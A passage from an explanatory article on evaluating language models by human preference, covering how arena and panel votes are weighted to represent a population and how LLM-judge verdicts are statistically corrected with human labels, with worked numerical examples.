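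Zou, who works for the company Profound, asked which assistants people use, not which answers they prefer, but votes from a sample of users would raise the same problem. The user weights are also estimates, since they rely on adoption rates from other surveys. Even "AI users" may be too broad a population for a company with one product, since people who mainly use Claude were 33 years old on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. The task matters too, since Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but 33% of those who used AI for coding.

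### HUMAINE, a ranking with census weights

HUMAINE is a public leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Petrova and colleagues, who built it, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. They divided recruitment into 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Participants earned £9 an hour and could take part once for each stratum they belonged to.

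Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three rounds, the participant picked a winner or called a tie, both overall and on four narrower questions. Both models get the same requests this way, but the conversation is slightly artificial because every follow-up has to suit two different answers. For example, no single reply fits both models if one asks a clarifying question and the other guesses.

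Petrova and colleagues analysed the votes with a *hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model*, which extends Bradley–Terry to handle ties and differences between groups:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν. The number ν measures how readily people call ties, and η is A's advantage in the eyes of a particular rater:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

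Each model has a general score, θ. The term u adds up three adjustments to it, for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If ν is 0.22, two equal models tie 10% of the time. Suppose A's general score is 0.20 higher than B's. If a rater's groups add 0.09 to that gap before the division by √3, A wins 56% of the time and loses 34%. If they subtract 0.09, A wins 52% and loses 38%.

The statistical model is hierarchical because it estimates how much groups generally differ and pulls each group's adjustments towards zero accordingly, so a few unusual votes can't move a group very far. To produce the main ranking, Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments using population weights and added the result to each AI model's general score. They then calculated the expected number of points each AI model would earn from one match against each of the other 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6%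 probability of being the best model.

Rankings varied most by age: on average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium fell from first among Americans aged 18 to 34 to fifth among those aged 55 and over, and from second to tenth in the UK. Such shifts look large partly because many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied. As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so differences in taste may not fully explain the shifts.

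The youngest group called a tie in 9.7% of overall comparisons and the oldest in 12.5%. Tie rates varied far more by question than by age. Participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety, probably because most of the conversations gave the models little opportunity to behave unethically. With that many ties, a population-weighted ranking on trust, ethics and safety would rest on about a third of the votes.

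### Averaging scores or averaging votes

HUMAINE averages the groups' scores and then converts the result into probabilities, so it predicts the vote of one imaginary person with average tastes. Post-stratification, as in the earlier example, averages the groups' vote probabilities, so it predicts the share of votes that the whole population would cast for A.

The answers are often almost the same. In the earlier example, 60% and 45% correspond to log-odds of 0.41 and −0.20. Their weighted average is −0.05, which converts to 48.8%. But suppose that A wins 95% of the votes among young people and 34% among the others. A's share of the population's votes is then 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 34% = 49%, so it narrowly loses. The weighted average of the log-odds is 0.24, which converts to 56%, so A wins. This happens because log-odds grow faster than vote share as the margin widens, which gives A's large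 win among young people more influence on the average.

This probably makes little difference to HUMAINE's ranking. Its model starts by assuming that groups differ only slightly, with typical adjustments below 0.1, and the two averages are nearly equal when differences are that small. The averaged probabilities are still the right figure for a reader who wants to know what share of adults would vote for a model.

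### How far HUMAINE represents the population

Petrova and colleagues overstate the case when they write on Prolific's website that the leaderboard "reflects the population rather than the sample". Everyone in the study had signed up to do paid tasks online, and a 70-year-old who does that may be unlike most other 70-year-olds. The weights cover age, ethnicity and politics but not education, even though AI use rises steeply with education in the outside surveys that Zou relied on. Neither country's census records which party people support, so the political weights have to come from another source, such as polls.

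Census weights make more sense for HUMAINE than they would for Zou's survey. HUMAINE recruited people by demographic group and gave each of them a conversation to judge, so it could include people who don't normally use AI. Adults in the two countries are therefore a reasonable target population, provided the panel's members resemble others in their demographic groups.

The additive adjustments are another weak point. If a model appealed only to older Democrats, the formula would attribute some of that appeal to all older people and some to all Democrats, and so predict that older Republicans liked the model too. Petrova and colleagues checked the tie rates for effects specific to a combination of traits. These effects explained between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the pair of traits. The largest effect was 2.0 percentage points in the US and 8.5 in the UK, where one combination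 had only 26 observations. A tie rate of about 10% has a standard error of about 6 points in a group that small, so chance could explain much of the UK figure. The test also used how often people called a tie, not which model they preferred, so it leaves the main assumption largely unchecked.

Prolific sells access to research participants and employs all three authors, so it benefits if people conclude that recruited panels are better than volunteer voters. However, Petrova and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and released the data, so anyone can refit the ranking without weights, or with combined effects, and see which models change rank.

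### Arenas whose voters choose themselves

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's voters select themselves twice, by deciding to use the site and then by deciding to vote. Caoui describes them as a specialised group that includes researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters. This description is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the battle log that Chen and colleagues analysed, which records no ages or occupations.

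The prompts give some indirect evidence. Caoui classified Arena's English-language battles from April to July 2025 and found that about 17% concerned mathematics or coding, compared with 5.1% of ChatGPT conversations that year. Caoui then reweighted the topics to match ChatGPT's in order to estimate how much consumers benefit from better models. This corrects the mix of requests, but the preferences within each topic are still those of Arena's visitors. For example, if engineers care more than other people about small differences in quality, they will also care more when they ask for recipes.

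France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run a public arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 250,000 votes on 104 models by February 2026, with about 89% of its prompts in French. Visitors don't need an account, and the site doesn't collect their age, education or occupation. This protects privacy and makes it easy to take part, but Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out weighting the votes to match the French population.

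They expect their users to be more interested in AI than most people. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science and education account for about 32% of prompt topics. A national digital-skills platform was due to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. If many of them vote, the ranking could shift towards students' preferences even if nobody changes their mind. Without demographic data, nobody could distinguish this shift from a real change in the models' appeal.

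The site also warns visitors that it may publish their prompts, which gives them a reason to leave out confidential work. Termignon and colleagues call the ranking indicative rather than definitive, and say it may not reflect how well models do professional tasks. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a separate study of the site's votes, adds that such rankings measure preference, not accuracy. The ranking combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to single messages, so a visitor who reacts to every message may have more influence than one who casts a single vote.

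Public arenas have an advantage over paid panels because many of their visitors bring a real request and know what they need, whereas a panel member may invent a topic to complete a paid task. But arena visitors also submit prompts just to test the models. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that their site's emphasis on French leads visitors to ask more questions about French culture than they would elsewhere.

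### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who voted resemble those who didn't. In the earlier example, A's true share is 60% among young people and 45% among the others. Suppose that half of the others are confident with computers and prefer A 60% of the time, while the rest prefer it 30% of the time. If an online panel reaches only the confident half, A gets 60% in both groups. The weighted result is therefore 60% whatever the weights, while the true figure is 48.75%.

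Sarig and colleagues give the example of a 1936 poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*. The magazine polled 10 million Americans by mail, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine's mailing lists missed many poorer voters, but later research attributes most of the error to who replied, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to return their ballots. Weighting by income could have corrected for the gaps in the lists, but not for the difference in willingness to reply if Roosevelt's opponents were more willing at every level of income.

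Weighting also needs some voters in every group. Suppose that nobody over 75 votes, that they make up 10% of the population, and that A gets 52% among everyone else. A's overall share could then be anywhere from 46.8% to 56.8%. Without votes from that group, an analyst can narrow this range only by assuming something about them, for example that people over 75 would vote like those aged 65 to 75.

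When groups ask about different topics, changing a group's weight also changes the mix of topics. If older people ask more about health, giving their votes more weight makes health questions count for more. That is correct for a ranking of how well models serve people in their own use, but not for a company that will use the model only for tax advice. The company needs votes on tax questions from each group of its customers.

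### Panels drawn by lottery

*Sortition*, which many citizens' assemblies use, selects people by lottery while guaranteeing a set mix of groups. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied it to 1,394 raters from the PRISM dataset, with quotas to match American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. The largest panel that came within 10% of every quota had 145 people, because some groups had too few raters for a larger one.

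Many different panels satisfy the quotas, and the algorithm assigns each one a probability of being drawn in the lottery. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. An evaluator can draw one *hard panel* and ignore everyone else's votes. A *soft panel* keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of selection, so that someone with a 60% chance counts six times as much as someone with a 10% chance. In both versions, Sana and colleagues averaged each person's comparisons first, so that prolific raters gained no extra influence. They prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the average objective over all the hard panels the lottery could draw.

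The panels were used to train models, not to rank them. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The model trained on the hard panel won 61.8% of comparisons against the model trained on all raters, while the one trained on the soft panel won only 52.0% against that same model.

Representativeness is unlikely to explain most of that gap, since the two panels have the same objective on average. The panel drawn may have done well by chance. The amount of data may also matter, because the models trained on the two smallest datasets did best. Sana and colleagues found the same order after training those two models for fewer steps, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The 52.0% result is better evidence about weighting because both models learned from the same comparisons, though equalising the raters' influence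 could also have contributed.

The panel matched American adults on seven traits, but nationality wasn't one of them, and only 56 of the 145 members were in the United States. The method also uses only the selection stage of a citizens' assembly. Assembly members hear evidence and discuss it before they decide, whereas PRISM's participants rated answers on their own.

A leaderboard could use the same lottery to choose its voters. With one vote from each of 145 people, the margin of error on a pair of models would be about 8 points, too wide to separate the leading models. The margin could shrink if each person judged many prompts, but disagreement between people would still limit how much.

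### Who ought to count

Better data can settle whether a sample matches a population, but not whether that population should be the one to decide. In the earlier example, 52.5% would be the correct figure for a product whose users are half young, and 48.75% for the public as a whole.

One position is that users should decide, since they chose the product and have to live with its answers, but a poor product changes who its users are. If a model serves older people badly, they stop using it, and its rating rises because they no longer vote. Petrova and colleagues warn of a similar loop when developers tune models on feedback from a narrow group of technically skilled people.

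A democratic position gives every member of the public an equal say. Sana and colleagues lean towards this position because they see the choice of raters as a choice of whose values a model learns. But they concede that quotas are imperfect proxies for values and that demographic balance doesn't by itself make a decision democratically legitimate. Critics can also object that the democratic position gives a vote to people who know little about the product and have nothing at stake.

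Political philosophers have long debated a third option, the *all-affected principle*, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For a model that screens job applications, that would include the applicants, who never see its answers and wouldn't appear in an employer's user survey. The principle is appealing but hard to apply, because no census lists the people a model affects, and the principle gives no rule for how much more a badly affected person should count than a slightly affected one.

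Others would defer to experts, at least on questions with correct answers. The case for this is strongest when experts notice mistakes that everyone else would want to avoid, and weakest when they just prefer a different tone. Small groups can also be outvoted when all votes count equally, and conditions such as local stability protect only groups large enough to claim a place near the top of the ranking.

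The case for counting all adults seems strongest when people can't easily avoid a model, for example because a public service depends on it. It is weaker for a writing tool that people choose and can easily replace. Publishers can often leave the choice of population to the reader by reporting results for each group. With 60% support among young people and 45% among everyone else, A wins in any population that is more than one-third young. A company whose customers are mostly students and a ministry that serves everyone can both use those two numbers, even though they should choose different models.

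## Using language models to estimate a population's preference

Reporting results for each group requires votes from every group, and human votes are slow and expensive to collect. An LLM judge can compare 100,000 pairs of answers cheaply, but its verdicts alone can't show what any group of people prefers. Human votes, called calibration labels, on a few hundred of the same pairs show how the judge's verdicts relate to the votes of particular people. The corrected result estimates how those people would have voted on all the other pairs, so the people who supply the labels determine the estimand.

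### Correcting a judge with two agreement rates

Medical screening has the same problem. A test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are sick. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a 1978 correction for screening tests to LLM judges.

Suppose raters prefer A to B in a share *h* of comparisons. Let q_A be the chance that the judge picks A when the raters prefer A, and q_B the chance that it picks B when they prefer B. The judge picks A when it agrees with raters who prefer A and when it contradicts raters who prefer B, so its overall rate is

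p = h q_A + (1 − h)(1 − q_B)

Solving for h gives the human rate:

h = (p + q_B − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

Suppose the judge picks A in 55% of comparisons. If its agreement rates with one pool of raters are q_A = 0.80 and q_B = 0.70, the estimated rate at which those raters prefer A is 0.25/0.50 = 50%, a tie. If its agreement rates with a second pool are q_A = 0.78 and q_B = 0.62, the same verdicts give 0.17/0.40 = 42.5%, so A loses. Both estimates can be correct, because each describes the preference of the pool that supplied the labels.

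The correction requires both q_A and q_B. Swapping the first pool's rates, so that q_A is 0.70 and q_B is 0.80, raises the estimated human rate from 50% to 70%. A developer who reports only that a judge "agrees with humans 75% of the time" hasn't given enough information to correct the judge's results.

The target also depends on how the evaluator combines the raters' votes. Lee and colleagues assume that raters don't disagree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A on every pair. If each label is one person's vote, the target is 60%. If each label is the majority vote of a three-person panel, the target is how often A wins the panel, which is about 65% of the time. With very large panels, it approaches 100%.

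### When human votes alone are more precise

An evaluator with 200 human votes could also ignore the judge and count the votes directly, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in the first example. Using the same 200 votes to estimate the judge's agreement rates gives a margin of about 12 points, even with unlimited LLM verdicts and equal numbers of labels for A and B. The correction divides by q_A + q_B − 1, which is 0.5 here, so it doubles any error in the numerator.

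Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than counting. If the two agreement rates are equal and the human rate is close to 50%, the correction is more precise only when the agreement rates are above about 0.85. When both agreement rates are 0.90, it is more precise for any human rate between about 17% and 83%.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges did. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Lee and colleagues suggest that better judges may eventually be accurate enough on Arena too, but disagreement between voters limits how often any judge can agree with them. If voters split 70–30 on every pair, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random voter only 70% of the time.

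Correcting GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with a random 10% of the human labels removed bias, bringing the average error in six models' estimated win rates close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rates in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models that are close in quality.

### When the judge treats two models differently

Measuring the agreement rates once and reusing them for every model saves labels, but it is safe only if the rates do not differ between models.

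Suppose models C and D each compete against the same baseline, and raters prefer C to the baseline 60% of the time and D 55% of the time. In C's comparisons, the judge agrees with raters 70% of the time, whether they prefer C or the baseline. The judge is biased toward D's style, so it picks D 80% of the time when raters prefer D, but picks the baseline only 60% of the time when raters prefer the baseline. Its verdicts give C a win rate of 54% and D 62%. Correcting both with C's agreement rates gives 60% and 80%. The correction widens D's lead from 8 points to 20, when D should trail C by 5.

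Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. The judges graded exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct or incorrect. The true gap in accuracy was known from an answer key. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
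|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Same agreement rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma had a small lead, but the estimate using shared rates showed it losing by a large margin with apparent certainty. Using separate rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

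Fiedler recommends checking q_A + q_B − 1, known as Youden's J, for each model before trusting a correction. In biology, J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a clear warning. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been due to chance, but shared rates gave a misleading result. Equal values of J don't guarantee equal agreement rates. In the example with C and D, J is 0.4 for both models, so the evaluator can find the problem only by comparing q_A and q_B separately.

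### Predicting every vote and correcting the predictions

Prediction-powered inference makes fuller use of the same labels. It starts from the human votes and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample:

estimate = human rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

Suppose raters prefer A on 52% of 200 labelled pairs. The judge picks A on 58% of those pairs but on 55% of all pairs, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many pairs that favour A. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (55 − 58) = 50.5%. If the labelled pairs are a random sample, the difference in brackets averages zero, so the estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. A poor judge adds little information, so the best λ is close to zero.

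The next table compares the methods, assuming a human rate of 50%, equal agreement rates, unlimited LLM verdicts and 200 randomly chosen labels. Each entry is the number of ordinary human votes that would give the same precision.

| Both agreement rates | Counting the votes | Agreement-rate correction | Prediction-powered, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 200 | 38 | 238 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 113 | 313 |
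| 0.85 | 200 | 192 | 392 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 356 | 556 |

The prediction-powered estimate is always worth 200 more votes than the agreement-rate correction because it also uses the raters' votes as direct evidence about the human rate. The judge improves the estimate only modestly at the accuracy typical of Arena votes. In Fiedler's biology test, the prediction-powered estimate at least had the right sign but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

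Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, extended this approach from single rates to whole rankings. They estimate each model's win rate among the people who supply the human votes, with every opponent equally common and the order of the answers random. A tie counts as a win for neither model. They estimate all the win rates together and construct a region that should contain the true values, then check which models' win rates the region separates.

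Suppose the estimated win rates of four models are 62%, 51%, 49% and 30%, and the region separates every pair except the middle two. Then the first model can only rank 1st, the middle two can each rank 2nd or 3rd, and the last can only rank 4th. Chatzi and colleagues prove that, with enough human votes, the probability that every model's true rank is in its set of possible ranks is at least the chosen level, such as 95%. They assume nothing about how well the LLM judge agrees with people, but the human votes must come from the same mix of prompts and models as the judge's verdicts. The guarantee covers only the population that cast the human votes.

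Tests of the method used Arena votes, with GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4 as judges. Sets of ranks built from LLM verdicts alone often missed the ranking based on human votes, while the corrected sets were more likely to contain it. An interval based only on LLM verdicts can be very narrow because there are so many verdicts, but it measures uncertainty about the judge's preference, not people's.

Frauen and colleagues estimate their ranking scores with DMLRank, which accounts for a platform collecting votes more often on some prompts than on others. It first trains a model to predict the vote on every pair for every prompt, and an LLM judge's verdict can be one of the inputs. It then uses the observed votes to correct the average prediction, dividing each prediction error by the probability that the platform collected that vote. It predicts each vote with a model trained on other votes, so that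 overfitting doesn't make the errors too small.

Suppose the predicted probability that A beats B averages 60% over 1,000 prompts, half of them about coding. The platform collects votes on 30% of the coding prompts (150) and 10% of the others (50). A gets 15 fewer votes than predicted on the coding prompts and 10 fewer on the others. The correction is −(15/0.3 + 10/0.1)/1,000 = −0.15, which lowers the estimate from 60% to 45%.

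For other scores, DMLRank also multiplies each error by how strongly the score depends on it. The Bradley–Terry projection uses log-odds, which change about five times as fast near 95% as near 50%, so a one-percentage-point error needs a much larger correction when one option is strongly preferred.

In simulations with 1,000 prompts, nominal 95% intervals based on uncorrected predictions contained the true scores only 9–17% of the time. With the correction, they did so 90–94% of the time, and the average error fell by about half or more. Better judges reduced the error further, but Frauen and colleagues simulated the judges by adding noise to the true vote probabilities, so the experiment can't show how much a real LLM judge would help. They also derived a rule for choosing which pairs to send to human raters. The rule favours pairs that are cheap to label, that people disagree on and that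 affect the score. It lowered the average error by only 4–15% compared with random choice, less than the margins of error around those averages.

In large samples, DMLRank's intervals are valid for the people who vote on the platform if positivity and the missing-at-random assumption hold. If the missing-at-random assumption fails, even an accurate judge can't fix the problem, because the correction uses only the votes that people chose to cast.

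### A human score behind the judge's score

With very few human votes, an evaluator can get more precise results by assuming that human preferences have a particular relationship to the judge's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present a model of this kind called Bridge. For comparisons without ties, it assumes that

judge's log-odds = β × human log-odds + γ × difference in features

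The features might include length, bold text and creativity. The judge's log-odds come from the probabilities it assigns to each verdict, or from asking it the same question many times. The human votes determine β and γ. An analyst needs these votes to separate the judge's preferences from the quality of the answers. γ then measures how the judge's preferences differ from the raters'.

For example, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated γ for length at −0.54 for GPT-4.1 on Arena data, which means that the model gave length less weight than Arena's voters did. Suppose β is 1 and the judge gives the longer answer a 62% chance of being preferred, or log-odds of 0.5. If that answer is one standard deviation longer, Bridge predicts human log-odds of 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04, meaning that 74% of voters would choose it.

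All six judges in the study gave less weight to length and creativity than Arena voters did, and more weight to bold text. This is consistent with the evidence that LLM judges reward empty elaboration, because the study compared the judges with voters, not with a measure of factual accuracy. A judge can favor length so much that it assesses accuracy poorly, and still favor it less than Arena voters do. Removing that judge's preference for length would make it worse at predicting their votes.

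With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge predicted human judgements better than raw LLM verdicts did, even without any features. It did about as well as ordinary logistic regression on Arena votes and better on BigGen Bench, where people rate single answers.

Bridge identifies the human preference by assuming that the listed features and the stretching factor β explain every difference between the judge and the raters. Two comparisons with the same features and the same verdict probability must then have the same human vote probability. Suppose the features don't distinguish practical questions from jokes, and the judge gives A a 70% chance on both, but 90% of raters prefer A on the practical questions and only 50% on the jokes. If the labels contain equal numbers of both, Bridge predicts roughly 70% for each. That is the right average for the labels, but if 80% of a product's requests are for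 jokes and the rest are practical questions, A's true share is 58%.

Maia Polo and colleagues added a curved effect of the features to test what happens when the linear formula is wrong. The average error in the predicted human probabilities rose from 0.2 percentage points to 4.5 with a moderate distortion and 11.7 with the most severe one. But the distortion depended only on features that Bridge already included, so the test doesn't cover a missing feature.

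*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the human scores for the models are a combination of components found in the scores of many LLM judges. These components are a consensus, which all the judges share to some degree, and a few patterns along which they disagree. DIAL finds them after removing each judge's position bias. In the simplest version, the human scores are the consensus multiplied by one number, which DIAL estimates from the human votes.

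DIAL needs much less human data than ranking models from human votes alone. To rank 20 models, its simplest version has one free parameter to estimate instead of 19. In simulations where DIAL's restriction held, this version reduced the error by a factor of 8 to 14 with up to 200 human votes. On the real Arena data, fewer than 800 human votes didn't always produce finite Bradley–Terry scores on their own, but DIAL's rankings still agreed well with held-out human votes.

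If the restriction is false, more human votes can't fix the ranking. Suppose the judges' consensus scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, but the human scores are 1, −1 and 0. When all pairs are equally common, the simplest version fits the human votes best by multiplying the consensus scores by about 0.43. It then predicts that people choose B over C 60% of the time, but they do so only 27% of the time.

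Cai and colleagues calculate that, for 20 models, the restricted version has the lower expected error as long as the number of human votes times the restriction's extra log loss per vote is below 9. If that loss is 0.01 nats, the restriction helps up to about 900 votes and hurts after that. DIAL therefore also has an adaptive version, in which human votes can change the consensus itself as they accumulate. It chooses how much weight to give the LLM judges by estimating how well each weight would predict a human vote left out of the fit. When the LLM data were scarce, this version kept improving with more human votes, while the fixed one barely changed.

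### Checking whether a judge is good enough

Developers often choose a judge by how often it agrees with human votes. This can lead them to choose the wrong judge when several answers are acceptable, a problem known as rating indeterminacy. Suppose that one answer is clearly better in 60 of 100 comparisons and that both are fine in the other 40, but raters must always choose one. In those 40 cases, they pick the longer answer 32 times out of habit. One judge gets 54 of the clear cases right and always picks the longer answer in the others, so it agrees with the raters 86 times. Another gets all 60 right and ignores length in the rest, so it agrees about 80 times. Developers would therefore choose the first judge, even though it got six of the clear cases wrong.

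If raters could mark every acceptable answer, the second judge would score 100 and the first 94. Scoring judges this way is better for an evaluator who wants to find bad answers. But if the estimand is the share of people who would pick each model, the judge also has to predict people's habit of choosing longer answers, and the first judge may be more useful.

Another difficulty is that few comparisons have both a human vote and an LLM verdict. Spreading 200 human votes evenly over 20 models gives about one vote for each of the 190 pairs and about 20 votes involving each model. If raters prefer a given model in ten of those votes and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time, that agreement rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the judge treats that model like the others. Adding LLM verdicts on comparisons without human votes doesn't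 help, because measuring how the judge and the raters differ requires comparisons that have both.

The shared comparisons may also be unrepresentative. If a company asks people to vote only when the judge's confidence is low, the labels will make the judge look less accurate than it is on other pairs. DMLRank corrects for this by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of being collected, but a vote that had one chance in 1,000 then counts 1,000 times. DIAL can work when some models have no human votes, but only because it uses its restriction to fill in their scores.

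A judge can also do better than most individual raters and still be a poor substitute for a group. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 36 people rated how well types of advertisement fitted different places in a chatbot's answer. A GPT-5 judge tracked the average of the other raters better than 29 of the 36 individuals did, but its ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the people's average.

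This is a low bar, because each person's ratings contain noise that averaging removes. Suppose one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the population average, and people's errors are independent. The average of two people's ratings has a correlation of 0.63, and the average of three people's has 0.71. In that population, a judge with a correlation of 0.66 would be worth slightly more than two raters. Asking more people would keep improving the human average, but asking the same judge again wouldn't remove its systematic errors. A high correlation with the average also doesn't show whether the judge can predict pairwise votes, or whether the population contains two groups who disagree.

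### Moving a correction to other people, models or times

A correction is valid beyond the labels used to estimate it only if the relationship between the judge's verdicts and the human votes stays the same. That relationship can change when the raters change. In the first example, applying the first pool's agreement rates to the second pool would give 50% instead of the correct 42.5%. Jha found that LLM judges can agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, so crowdworkers' labels can't simply replace experts' labels.

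Post-stratification also works on corrected rates. If the first pool represents young people, who make up a quarter of the population, and the second represents everyone else, the estimate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 42.5% ≈ 44.4%. Telling the judge to answer as an older person can't replace the second pool's labels, because checking its predictions would still require older people's votes.

Some changes are harmless for one method but not for another. Suppose that raters prefer A in 50% of the old comparisons and 80% of the new ones, while the judge's agreement rates stay at 0.80 and 0.70. The judge now picks A 70% of the time, and the agreement-rate correction gives the correct (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/0.50 = 80%. A prediction-powered estimate with λ = 1 that reused the old labels would subtract the judge's old 5-point overestimate and give 65%. Lee and colleagues prefer the agreement-rate correction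 for this reason, despite its lower precision.

Agreement rates can change even if the judge behaves exactly as before. Suppose that a judge always picks the answer that most raters prefer. On the old pairs, raters split 90–10, and half of the pairs favour A, so both agreement rates are 0.90. The new models are closer in quality, so raters split 60–40, and 70% of the pairs favour A. The judge picks A 70% of the time, and correcting this with the old agreement rates gives an estimated vote share for A of (0.70 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 75%. The true share is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. New models are often close to the current leaders, so this error is likely in the comparisons that leaderboard readers care about.

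Changing the prompts can have a similar effect. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez (2026) found that human rankings of models varied substantially with the type of prompt. Cai and colleagues tested the hypothesis that DIAL's consensus, learned from all Arena prompts, could describe human votes on non-English prompts. With all the non-English calibration labels, the test rejected this hypothesis in every random split where it could run. When they rebuilt the consensus from LLM verdicts on non-English prompts, the test did not reject the new consensus in any split. The judges' scores could still predict human votes on non-English prompts, but only with a consensus learned from those prompts.

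The relationship between a judge's verdicts and people's preferences can change over time. A company may update its judge without changing the name, or people may become harder to please, as the rising share of "both are bad" votes on Arena suggests. An evaluator can rerun the updated judge on the old labelled answers to measure its agreement with the old raters, but needs new votes to tell whether people have changed.

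A random sample of 100 new votes from the target population gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is enough to show that an estimate of 75% is wrong when the true figure is 54%, but not that an estimate of 50% is wrong when the true figure is 42.5%. Reliably detecting the smaller error would take several hundred votes, and the evaluator could then estimate the target population's preference directly from those votes.
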